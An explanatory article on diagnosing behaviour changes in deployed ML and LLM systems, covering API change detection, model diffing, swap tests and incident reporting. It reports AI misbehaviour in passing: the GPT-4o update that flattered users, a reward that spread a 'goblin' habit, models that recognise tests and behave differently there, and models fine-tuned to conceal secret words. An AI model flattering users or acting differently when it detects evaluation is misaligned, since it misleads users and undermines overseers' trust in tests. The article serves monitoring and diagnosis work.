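Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, February 2026) describes a successor that works without them. It searches for border inputs, which are prompts on which two candidates for the first token are almost exactly tied.

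If one token leads the other by a score of $g$, the model picks it with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g/T}}$$

If the two tokens are exactly tied, $p$ is 50% at any temperature above zero. Suppose a small update gives one token a lead of 0.05. At a temperature of 1, $p$ rises to 51%, and an observer would need thousands of replies to notice. At 0.01, it rises to 99.3%, so a prompt that used to produce both answers equally often now almost always produces the same one. The Fisher information each reply carries about the lead is $p(1-p)/T^2$. As the temperature falls towards zero, this grows without limit if the tokens are tied, but shrinks to zero if one is clearly ahead.

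Exact ties should almost never happen, but limited numerical precision and batch-dependent outputs create many. To find them, testers send many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that get more than one answer. This worked on about three quarters of 131 commercial endpoints.

The team monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days with up to five such prompts each, and found lasting changes on eight. The provider Together AI's public changelog explained one of these. On January 29, it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one with twice as many weights. This is good evidence that the method detects real changes, but the test did not identify the cause.

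### Comparing two versions

An investigator with access to both versions can give them the same prompts and compare the outputs. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, had five OpenAI models write 2,000 fictional reviews each, along with news stories and tweets. They scored every text for features such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary, then compared the distributions with KS tests. Simple features were enough to tell the models apart. However, the models ranged from OpenAI's weakest to one of its strongest at the time, so the result doesn't show that the method would detect a small update.

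A list of features also limits what an investigator can find, since few people would have thought to count references to goblins. An LLM can instead describe in ordinary language how two models' behaviour differs. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a text's internal representation into thousands of features that people can often interpret. The two performed about equally well, and the LLM usually found the more abstract differences. A company may therefore lose little by not having access to a model's internals.

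Model diffing is the comparison of two models' internals. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) likens it to version control, which lets a programmer see what changed in a program without rereading all of it. A common tool is the crosscoder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that it translates both models' activations (the numbers inside each network as it processes a text) into one shared set of features. A feature that is much more active in one model than in the other is a candidate for what changed.

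A newer approach describes the difference directly in words. It uses a natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One LLM, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to contain much of the original's information.

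Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether this works on the difference between two versions of a model. If $h_p(x;\theta)$ is the activation at token position $p$ when a model with weights $\theta$ processes text $x$, the difference is

$$\Delta_p(x) = h_p(x;\theta_{\text{new}}) - h_p(x;\theta_{\text{old}})$$

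The verbalizer had only processed whole activations from the old model, so it might not describe a difference sensibly. The team first tested this within a single model, using word analogies. For example, they took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man" and added the one for "woman". Across 30,176 such combinations, the expected fourth word (here "queen") appeared in the descriptions 80% to 87% of the time, depending on the model, and the subtracted word almost never did. Association with a single word explains little of this, because the combination still produced the expected word 77% to 82% of the time in cases where the added word alone never did.

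The comparison of versions used four open models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Each model had 20 fine-tuned versions, each trained to conceal a different secret word. The team gave the same text to the original and the fine-tuned version, subtracted one activation from the other, and passed the difference to the verbalizer. The verbalizer's description counted as a success if it contained the secret word. The method recovered the word for most versions, and further training on activation differences improved results on versions left out of that training.

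The most informative positions came before the user's message. An LLM's activation at any position depends only on the text up to that position, so the activations before the message are the same whatever the user asks. An investigator therefore doesn't need to guess which question would trigger the new behaviour or to have the fine-tuned model generate any text.

A single secret word is unusually easy to recognize in a description, though. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that, on models that had become broadly harmful after narrow fine-tuning, the method did better than comparing outputs but worse than the best existing tools. A difference in activations also doesn't prove that the output depends on it, so if a description mentions phone footers, the triage company should still delete some footers and run both versions.

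Researchers who build such tools have become more modest about what they can achieve soon. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how models work, which had proved difficult. The team now concentrates on uses that could help within 6 to 18 months, including finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Tools that turn activations into text already contribute to Anthropic's monitoring, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had announced a similar shift by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier.

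Some researchers are more optimistic. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire estimates that roughly 90% of the neuron directions in one open model have one main function, as Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *I Can See Everything*. If that holds up, comparing versions should get easier. But a list of the parts that changed would not explain why training changed them.

### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI's investigation of its models' tendency to mention goblins is one of the few public accounts that trace a change in behaviour to a reward. It is best read as a series of inferences, some stronger than others.

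OpenAI first found that something had changed. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the word "goblin" a few times asked for it to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. At that point the company did not consider the rise alarming.

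GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase, and this time the company looked at where it occurred. The "Nerdy" personality's 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions make its rate about 78 times the rate elsewhere:

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

If the models had just picked up a trend from the internet, the mentions should have been spread more evenly. But the concentration doesn't show that training caused it. The personality's prompt included an instruction to be playful, which might have been enough to produce the mentions of goblins, and users who choose a nerdy assistant may talk about fantasy games more than others do.

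To look for a cause in training, OpenAI used Codex to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained the creature words with outputs for the same task that didn't. The Nerdy reward scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Comparing outputs for the same task rules out the explanation that some tasks call for goblins. It doesn't show whether the reward favoured the word itself or a jokey style that came with it. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with a duller word in the same answers and scoring them again.

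The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it did not obviously explain goblins elsewhere. But during training, goblin mentions had also risen in responses without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion. This is compatible with mentions being concentrated in Nerdy responses. For example, if the rate triples from 1 in 100 to 3 in 100 with the prompt, and from 1 in 8,000 to 3 in 8,000 without it, the habit has spread but is still 80 times as common with the prompt.

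OpenAI attributes the habit to a feedback loop. The reward made goblins more common in the model's outputs, and some of those outputs became examples for later fine-tuning, which made the habit stronger. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

Later events support the view that the habit was in the weights. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. GPT-5.5 never had the personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 because its training had started before anyone found the cause. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data for future models. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, it added an instruction to the prompt that suppresses the habit but doesn't remove it, so the mentions return if a user deletes the instruction.

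The strongest test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the reward, but OpenAI did not report doing this. Its account also doesn't establish why a reward for nerdiness gave higher scores to mentions of creatures. Perhaps whatever produced the scores treated odd metaphors as a sign of playfulness, but that is a guess. The reason hardly matters for the repair, since removing the reward should work either way. It matters more for prevention, because a team that doesn't know why one reward had this effect can't predict what the next one will encourage.

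### A new habit or a new reliance

A model that mentions goblins more often has a new output habit, but it doesn't necessarily respond differently to any feature of the input. A team that counts only outputs can easily miss this distinction. Some invented figures for the triage model illustrate this, showing the share of messages marked urgent when engineers run the same messages with and without a phone footer.

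| | No footer | Footer | Reliance on the footer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 10% | 12% | 2 points |
| New version with a changed habit | 20% | 22% | 2 points |
| New version with a changed reliance | 10% | 20% | 10 points |

Anyone who looked only at messages with footers would see that urgent verdicts had risen from 12% to 20% or 22%, but could not tell which kind of change had happened. Comparing the original and edited copies of each message distinguishes the kinds of change. In general, the engineers need outputs from both versions of the model on both copies of each message, with the same context and settings. They then calculate $R$ for each version and subtract the old value from the new one.

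The goblin investigation showed that one of the model's habits had changed. OpenAI varied only one input, the Nerdy prompt, and whether the model came to rely on it more depends on how its effect is measured. In the example of tripled rates, the prompt multiplies mentions by 80 both before and after, but the increase it causes grows from about 1 percentage point to about 3. OpenAI did not show that anything in users' own messages had gained influence over the model.

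Between March and June 2023, GPT-4 became much more likely to answer "composite", and its answer also largely stopped depending on the number. The March version called 70.4% of composites and 1.8% of primes composite, a difference of nearly 69 points. For the June version, the figures were 99.8% and 97.6%, a difference of about 2 points.

### An update that passed its tests

The sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is the more worrying case, because the unintended feature was in the input, namely what the user seemed to want to hear. It was also harder to detect than the goblins, which software can count, because someone has to judge whether an answer is too agreeable.

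Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual evaluations and an A/B test, and the small share of users who received the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, mostly in its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI followed the evaluation and A/B test results over these impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

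The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because its measures included the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update's new reward used. If people tend to approve of flattering answers, the reward makes the model more flattering and the test records that as an improvement. Testing with more users would have made the estimate more precise but would not have corrected this error. The expert testers were useful because their judgment did not depend on whether users were pleased.

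The rollout finished on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday OpenAI could tell from early use that something was wrong. It changed the standing instructions that night, which quickly reduced the problem, and began the rollback the next day. OpenAI didn't need to know the exact cause of the behaviour to fix it by restoring the old version.

That cause is less certain than the origin of the goblins. The update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI initially thought each may have contributed. The rollback ties the behaviour to the update as a whole, but only retraining with one change removed at a time would show how much each mattered.

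A direct test of sycophancy would have measured how much each version relied on the user's attitude. Engineers could have written pairs of requests for an opinion of the same business plan, one from an enthusiastic user and one from a doubtful user, and given them to both versions. Suppose the old version endorsed 55% of the plans when the user was enthusiastic and 45% when the user was doubtful, and the new version endorsed 70% and 30%. Both versions would have endorsed half of the plans overall, so a count of endorsements would show no change, but the effect of the user's attitude would have grown from 10 percentage points to 40.

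OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its release tests and now allows concerns about behaviour to block a release even when the measurements look good. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes fixed tests that the company repeats for each new generation of models. OpenAI also tracks signs of misbehaviour from one training step to the next during reinforcement learning. This tracking should make causes easier to find, because an engineer who knows when a behaviour appeared has fewer possible causes to check than one who can only compare two finished models.

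Such comparisons assume that a model behaves in tests as it does in ordinary use, but newer models often recognize tests. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were useful for ranking them. But a new version may score differently from the old one because it recognizes the test more often, and the company would have to compare the two on real traffic to find out.

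## Telling the explanations apart in one investigation

Each test described so far checks one explanation, but an engineer with a 7% error rate has to choose among all the explanations. This seems to be the hardest part of monitoring. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and trade sources. The most commonly reported difficulty, found in 31 of them, was working out which component had caused a problem. Tools for detecting problems were much more common than tools for explaining them, and no source covered a whole system from data preparation to the application that uses the model's outputs.

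Much of the work is still manual. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 practitioners and found that 70% had run into problems with a deployed system. Many still monitored by hand because automated tools were too complex or didn't suit their case. In focus groups run by Leest and colleagues, a participant described "a pretty busy two weeks" spent tracing a rise in false positives to a configuration change in the software that loads source data. Someone in the same session said the team recorded configuration versions, but nobody had connected those records to the alerts.

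### The swap test

If the company updated the model between the good week and the bad one, its engineers can run a swap test. They score the old and the new model on labelled messages from both weeks. Let $E(M,D)$ be the error rate of model $M$ on data $D$, with 0 for old and 1 for new. Then

$$E(M_1,D_1)-E(M_0,D_0)=\underbrace{E(M_0,D_1)-E(M_0,D_0)}_{\text{due to the data}}+\underbrace{E(M_1,D_1)-E(M_0,D_1)}_{\text{due to the model}}$$

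The data term is the rise that would have happened without the update. The model term is the amount the update adds on current messages, which is also the amount that rolling back would remove.

Suppose 30% of messages have a phone footer in both weeks, and the old model gets 4% wrong with or without one. Further training then makes the model rely on the footer, and its error rate on phone messages rises to 14%. The overall error rate is then 0.3 × 14% + 0.7 × 4% = 7%.

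| | Old messages | New messages |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 4% | 4% |
| New model | 7% | 7% |

The data term is zero and the model term is 3 points. The swap test attributes the rise to the update, but it doesn't show whether the footers are responsible. To find out, the engineers have to delete the footers and check whether the new model's error rate falls back to 4%.

The model term is usually more precise than the data term because both models process the same messages. If 34 of the 1,000 new messages go from right to wrong under the new model and 4 go from wrong to right, the paired test gives a $z$ of 4.9. The data term compares different messages, and with 1,000 labels a week its 95% error bar is about ±1.7 points.

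Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2025), in *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, use the same four scores to study retraining. For each of three algorithms, they trained one model on book reviews from 2013 and another on reviews from 2013 and 2014. They first relabelled half of the 2014 books as new items to force a change in the data. They expected the newer models to do worse on the 2013 test data, but for two of the algorithms the newer model did slightly better.

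Their design keeps the test data out of both models' training, and the triage company needs to do the same. If the new model was trained on the labelled messages from the good week, its score on them will be misleadingly high.

### When the data and the model change together

Now suppose the company ships the same update while footers go from 10% of messages to 30%.

| | Old messages (10% with footers) | New messages (30% with footers) |
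|---|---|---|
| Old model | 4% | 4% |
| New model | 5% | 7% |

The formula above changes the data first and attributes all three points to the model. Changing the model first attributes 1 point to the model (from 4% to 5%) and 2 points to the data (from 5% to 7%). Two of the three points arise only when both changes are present. Naszodi (2021), in *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think*, argues for reporting this joint part separately:

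$$I = E(M_1,D_1)-E(M_1,D_0)-E(M_0,D_1)+E(M_0,D_0)$$

Here $I$ is 7 − 5 − 4 + 4 = 2 points. Naszodi compares the problem to a cup of instant coffee, which needs both powder and water. Dividing the credit by order would credit the pleasure of drinking it to whichever ingredient went in last.

Averaging the two orders, as Zhang and colleagues do for shifts in data, assigns half of $I$ to the data and half to the model. The data then account for 1 point and the model for 2. These shares add up to the total, but the engineers could not observe a 1-point effect from the data, because the new messages add 0 points with the old model and 2 with the new one.

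An average can also hide a disagreement about direction. Economists have long used the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition to divide wage gaps between groups, and *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) notes that explaining gaps in model performance is a similar problem. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 139 subsets of intensive-care records, dividing the difference in death rates between men and women into a part explained by the patients' measurements on admission and a remainder.

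Switching the reference group reversed at least one part's sign in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with TabPFN, a pretrained transformer for tables. Most of these reversals could be noise, since only 2 of the 27 and 19 of the 76 were significant at the 5% level. Still, Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting both directions, which seems right for the swap test too. If new messages add 2 points of error under the old model and remove 1 point under the new one, reporting only the average of half a point would make it look as if the data hardly mattered.

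Unlike the economists, who must estimate the missing combinations with a regression, the triage engineers can run either model on either week's messages and measure all four error rates. The decision they face may also determine which order to use. A company considering a rollback has to process the new messages either way, so it should look at the model term on those messages, which is 3 points here.

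### A bound on the harm from retraining

Sometimes the old data still matter after an update. A hospital may retrain an imaging model on pictures from a new scanner while some of its patients still go through the old one. Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, which appeared in February, derive an upper limit on how much such an update can change the error on the old data. Leaving out two terms for the gap between each model's error on its sample and its true error, the argument goes round the other three sides of the swap table:

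$$\begin{aligned}|E(M_1,D_0)-E(M_0,D_0)| \le{}& |E(M_0,D_1)-E(M_0,D_0)|\\ &+|E(M_1,D_1)-E(M_0,D_1)|\\ &+|E(M_1,D_0)-E(M_1,D_1)|\end{aligned}$$

In the example where footers became more common, the right-hand side is 0 + 3 + 2 = 5 points, while the actual change on old messages is 1 point. The limit is loose because it adds absolute values, so a rise and a fall can't cancel. For the same reason, the terms don't measure how much each cause contributed to the change, although Anjidani and colleagues present them as an attribution.

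TRACE replaces each term with something easier to estimate. For the two data terms, it multiplies the distance between the old and new inputs by a measure of how much the model's loss changes when an input changes slightly. For the model term, it uses the average difference between the two models' outputs on the new inputs, which requires no labels.

Anjidani and colleagues tested a simplified score on 20 updates of an image model trained on photographs and then fine-tuned on sketches. The score had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the harm done on photographs, and at one threshold it separated harmful updates from harmless ones perfectly (AUC 1.0). A simple baseline that used the model's confidence reached an AUC of 0.98, so the score's advantage may be small.

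Another of their experiments shows why a large model term is poor evidence of harm. It compared two ways to choose new training images. After 250 labels, the one with the larger difference in outputs (67 against 45) had the smaller change in loss on photographs (4.5 against 5.1). TRACE also assumes covariate shift, so it offers no guarantee if the correct answers have changed. A company that still has labelled old messages can run both models on them and measure the change.

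### Predictions for five explanations

In the worked examples, each explanation predicts a different set of results. The table assumes that only one explanation is true and that the triage model has no random element. The repeat sample contains fresh messages, and the other three tests use the 1,000 labelled messages from the bad week.

| Explanation | Larger repeat sample | Swap test: old model on the logged inputs | Replay: clean copy on the original messages | Current model with footers deleted |
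|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | About 4% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Message-length drift | 7% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Serving fault | 7% | 7% | 4% | 7% |
| Exposed reliance | 7% | 7% | 7% | 3% |
| New reliance | 7% | 4% | 7% | 4% |

The swap test identifies only new reliance. In the other four rows, the old model also gets 7% wrong, so the whole rise appears in the data term, even when the cause is an unlucky sample or a program that cuts messages short. If nobody has updated the model, the "old" and "new" models are identical and the model term is zero.

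The swap test can't separate exposed reliance from ordinary drift, because in both cases either model gets 4% of the old messages and 7% of the new ones wrong. Deleting the footers does separate them. The error rate falls to 3% in both weeks if the cause is exposed reliance, but stays at 4% in the good week and 7% in the bad one if the cause is message-length drift.

Deleting footers would also lower the error rate if the system had started relying on them, so the engineers need the swap test as well to decide whether a rollback would help.

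Message-length drift has 7% in every column, so these four tests can support it only by ruling out other explanations. They can't rule out concept drift, which would produce the same row. To get positive evidence for message-length drift, the engineers have to reweight the old labelled messages by length.

Measured results will be less tidy. With 1,000 messages, a true error rate of 4% can easily measure anywhere from 2.8% to 5.2%. If deleting the footers leaves the error rate at 5%, the footer may be one of two causes, or the real cause may be missing from the table.

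### How much a result should count

A result supports one explanation over another to the extent that it is likelier under the first. Bayes' rule expresses this in odds:

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{result})}{P(B \mid \text{result})}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(\text{result} \mid A)}{P(\text{result} \mid B)}$$

Suppose past incidents suggest odds of 1 to 4 for a serving fault against drift, and the errors began to rise on the day of a software release. If a serving fault is the cause, there might be an 80% chance of that timing. If drift is the cause, the timing is a coincidence, and its chance depends on how often the company releases software. At a company that releases on two days out of five, the chance is 40%, so the timing is twice as likely under a serving fault as under drift, and the odds become 1 to 2. At a company that releases on one day in 20, the chance is 5%, so the timing is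 16 times as likely under a serving fault, and the odds become 4 to 1.

A test that changes no verdicts is also evidence. In the exposed-reliance example, the footer changes the verdict on at least 10% of phone messages. If the engineers delete the footer from 20 such messages and no verdict changes, the chance of that result under exposed reliance is at most $0.9^{20}$, or 12%. Under message-length drift, it is close to certain. Twenty unchanged verdicts therefore shift the odds against exposed reliance by a factor of about 8, and 50 would shift them by a factor of about 190.

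Drift alarms tend to have a ratio near 1 because harmless drift is common. One team in the focus groups got a clearer signal by looking for changes that occur together, such as a rise in a feature's missing values and a shift in the model's predictions. It once found that predictions had shifted in every customer subgroup, though in different directions. The team suspected an internal fault, since a national holiday would probably have affected only one country. The cause was an outage in a system that supplied its data.

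Engineers can multiply the ratios from several results only if the results are independent under each explanation. For example, a rise in the footer's average SHAP value and a rise in the share of messages with footers may both reflect the same change.

### Which test to run first

Cheap tests that change nothing should come before expensive ones and before any repair that is hard to undo. Before testing, the engineers should save the logs, the current weights and the settings, and pause any scheduled retraining. For the triage model, a sensible order would be:

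1. Compare the versions of the weights, software and settings in the two weeks. This takes minutes, and identical weights rule out new reliance.
2. Process the original messages with the old software and compare the results with the logged inputs. This needs no labels.
3. If the weights differ, run the swap test on messages that staff have already labelled.
4. Delete the footer, or whatever feature the errors have in common, and count the changed verdicts.
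5. Label a larger sample.
6. Retrain, if the evidence points to drift.

Labelling is slow, so the engineers should start it on the first day and continue it alongside the other steps. If the 7% came from only 100 messages, they should wait for the larger sample before doing anything that takes a lot of time or money.

Retraining comes last partly because it can fit the model to a temporary pattern. A focus-group participant described a case in which short-lived events had affected the training data. The retrained model had adapted to a pattern that no longer existed, and its performance fell.

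When a fault is causing serious harm, limiting the harm can come before finding the cause. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, studied incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the severe incidents they analysed, but only 7.6% of the fixes were changes to code. Engineers on call had little time and favoured quick measures such as rolling back. A rollback is a reasonable choice because it is easy to reverse and is also a rough test of whether something in the release caused the problem. Engineers should save the faulty version first, or they may be unable to reproduce the problem.

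In the same study, people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of those in other cloud services. An investigation of an LLM may therefore start from complaints, with no measured error rate. The engineers would then have to build a labelled sample before they could use most of the table above.

*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar order of checks, based on a diagram of what affects what. An engineer first finds the subsystem where a shift began, then looks for the faulty component, and considers changes in the outside world only if no internal cause turns up. The procedure can end in "cannot determine", for example when recorded customer activity has fallen and none of the known outside influences has changed. The paper works through example scenarios,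 but the proposal has not yet been tested experimentally. Even with such a diagram, failing to find an internal fault doesn't prove that the outside world changed.

### When the causes cannot be separated

Without a saved copy of the old model, the engineers can't measure how it would do on new messages. They may still have the other three error rates if they kept the old model's outputs for the old messages. Suppose the old model got 4% of the old messages wrong, and the new model gets 5% of the old messages and 7% of the new ones wrong. The update then added 1 point to the error rate on old messages. But rolling back would lower the error rate on new messages by 3 points if the old model would get 4% of them wrong, and by only 1 point if it would get 6% wrong.

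*LiveXiv* (2024), a benchmark whose questions change over time, estimates withdrawn models' scores on new questions from the results of a few models that are still available. Such an estimate depends on the same questions being hard for different models, so it could easily miss one model's unusual reliance on a footer. Keeping the old version is safer. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) lists pinned versions, change logs, regression tests and shadow evaluation among the ways to reduce the burden of retesting after an update. In shadow evaluation, a model processes live inputs but nobody acts on its outputs. A company that ran its old model this way for a few weeks after each update would have the missing error rate.

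Without input logs, the company can still recreate what the model received if it kept the original messages and the old software. If it kept only the messages, and a later release happened to repair the fault, the same model will now get 4% of the bad week's messages wrong instead of the recorded 7%. For a classifier without randomness, this difference shows that something in the software or settings changed, but not which part. If privacy rules also forced the company to delete the messages, a temporary fault and a temporary change in what customers wrote may be indistinguishable.

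Without labels, the engineers can still compare versions and inputs and count changed verdicts, but they can't measure harm or detect pure concept drift. Few monitoring systems seem to look for concept drift. Naveed and colleagues found such monitoring in only two of their 94 sources.

Engineers can handle several simultaneous changes if they can switch each one off separately. Three changes make eight combinations, and running all eight on the same messages gives an error rate for each combination, although how much of the error is attributed to each change may still depend on the order in which the changes are added. If the changes all went into one training run, as with the sycophantic GPT-4o update, each combination needs its own training run, which may be too expensive for a large model.

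A user who can reach a model only through an API has the fewest options. The user can resend saved prompts, compare the answers with earlier ones and edit the prompts to see which features matter. Suppose deleting a footer changed the share of urgent verdicts by 2 percentage points in January and by 10 in June, with the same messages and visible settings. The service has come to rely more on the footer, but the provider may have retrained the model or added a hidden instruction. If the provider still offers the January version, the user can run a swap test, as researchers did with the March and June versions of GPT-4. Even then, the provider may have changed the software that serves both versions, which only the provider can check.

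## What an error report records and what it leaves out

Many investigations start from a complaint. A customer might tell the triage company that her urgent message got no reply on Tuesday and that she missed a flight as a result. Her complaint describes the error, when it happened and the harm it caused, but not its cause, which could be noise, drift, a serving fault or reliance on an unintended feature.

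### Why more complaints may not help

Let $A$ and $B$ be two explanations. If the reports $r_1,\dots,r_n$ are independent under each of them, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(A \mid r_1,\dots,r_n)}{P(B \mid r_1,\dots,r_n)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(r_i \mid A)}{P(r_i \mid B)}$$

If every report is equally likely under both explanations, each likelihood ratio is 1, so their product is also 1, however large $n$ is. A thousand such complaints show that the problem is common, but they don't change the odds of drift versus a serving fault.

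The probabilities are rarely exactly equal. If each report were 5% more likely under $A$ than under $B$, 100 reports would multiply the odds by about 130. But an investigator would have to know the ratio to within a few percent to use this evidence. If a ratio of 0.95 is as plausible as 1.05, the same 100 reports might favour $B$ just as strongly.

Some errors also suggest their own cause. When Claude put a Thai word in the middle of an English answer in 2025, drift was never a likely explanation. An urgent message marked as routine gives much less indication of what caused the error.

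### Reports that cluster

The argument fails if the reports contain a detail that is more common under one explanation than another. Suppose a new version of the triage software handles half of the messages, and 17 of 20 complaints concern messages it handled. If the new version has tripled the error rate, three quarters of the complaints should come from it. If the version makes no difference, half should. The likelihood ratio is

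$$\left(\frac{0.75}{0.5}\right)^{17}\left(\frac{0.25}{0.5}\right)^{3}\approx 123$$

For finding out whether a new version is at fault, twenty complaints that include a version number are more useful than a thousand that don't. But we need to know how many messages each version handled. If the new version handled 85% of them, we would expect 17 of the 20 complaints to be about it even if the version made no difference. Publicity can also concentrate complaints on a new version, because users who have read that it is worse may report more of its errors.

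Complaints can hide a real cluster too. In the exposed-reliance example, 400 of 1,000 messages had a phone footer, and the model got 52 of those and 18 of the others wrong. Suppose 46 of the 52 were false alarms, which nobody complained about, and the other 6 were missed emergencies, as were 9 of the 18. The company then receives 15 complaints, one for each missed emergency, and 6 of them (40%) concern phone messages. Since 40% of all messages have footers, the complaints show no sign of a connection with phones, although deleting the footers would remove 40 of the 70 errors.

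### A status notice and a diagnosis

Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) was a short public notice that customers could follow while the company dealt with its quality problems. On September 9 it listed two bugs, with the affected models and dates for each. The second had affected some Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 requests from August 26 to September 5. On September 12 the company added Opus 3 to the models affected by this second bug. The notice gave no cause for either bug.

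Even so, a customer with dated logs could check whether its bad answers came from those models in those weeks, and perhaps stop looking for a fault in its own prompts. But the customer couldn't tell whether a particular bad answer came from one of the bugs, or whether the fault lay in routing, settings or arithmetic. Anthropic's engineers needed internal records and tests to find out. The postmortem, published eight days after the first details, listed three bugs instead of two.

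A status page exists mainly to tell customers whether a service works, so its brevity is reasonable. Anthropic also thanked users in the notice for detailed reports that had helped it identify and isolate the bugs.

### The AI Incident Database

Outsiders usually have only published accounts to work from. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI, relies largely on news articles, which seldom give a technical cause. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) proposes a way to infer one. An annotator labels the system's goal, such as translation, and retrieves earlier incidents with the same goal. The annotator then uses these incidents and expert knowledge to infer the likely technology and technical causes, such as "Concept Drift" or "Distributional Bias". The annotator marks each label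 "known" if nearly certain of it and "potential" if only fairly confident.

Pittaras and McGregor applied the system to 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time. Each incident received an average of 1.20 goals, 2.43 technologies and 3.78 causes. Of all the labels, 48.68% were known and 51.32% potential.

These figures imply about 304 labels, 148 of them known. The paper doesn't give separate percentages for causes, but it describes goals as nearly always known. If all of the roughly 49 goal labels were known, only about 99 of the other 255 labels (39%) were known. So for most incidents, the database probably contains several informed guesses about the cause.

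Marking guesses as guesses is good practice because readers can then leave them out. But annotators use the labels on earlier incidents to label later ones, so a wrong guess can spread. A count of "Concept Drift" labels would then partly measure what annotators expected to find.

The labels can also be too broad to suggest a repair. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minorities. The database attributes the remarks to distributional bias. With more information, an investigator might have found that the instructions given to human raters had biased the feedback used in training.

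### Reports on medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving medical devices. The reports go into a database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examines 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 about devices from a set of 823 that use AI or machine learning. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports.

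Many reports lacked basic facts:

| Missing field | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Event location | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Event date | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% may be too high, since the counts in the paper (610 of 943) come to 65%. In any case, about a third of the reports had no date, so they could not help an investigator match an error to a software release.

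Filling in these fields would not be enough to identify causes. MAUDE sorts events into malfunction, injury and death, and 91% of the AI reports were malfunctions. Both deaths involved users of the glucose monitor, but neither report indicated that the device was responsible. Another report, about a heart test that missed a serious problem, counted as an injury, although an analyst had made the mistake, not the software. MAUDE also has more detailed problem codes. According to *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, these map to 27 top-level categories, one of which covers software problems in both written programs and AI systems. A failed join and a learned shortcut would both belong in that category.

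Babic and colleagues also explain why some faults can't appear in a report on one patient. If a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, its estimate may still be right, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance and only 30 are ill, it is badly calibrated, but a report on any one of them wouldn't show this.

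MAUDE also offers no way to report covariate shift or concept drift, because neither counts as an adverse event. To detect that a model relies on an unintended feature, someone has to compare at least two patients who are alike in every medically relevant way. Babic and colleagues imagine, for example, a skin-cancer model that responds to the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin, and so gives more false alarms to paler patients.

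MAUDE also doesn't record how many times each device was used, so its reports don't give a failure rate. The glucose monitor's 275 reports could mean that it often fails, that many people use it, or that its maker reports diligently. Some came from users who had made a mistake, such as using an expired test strip.

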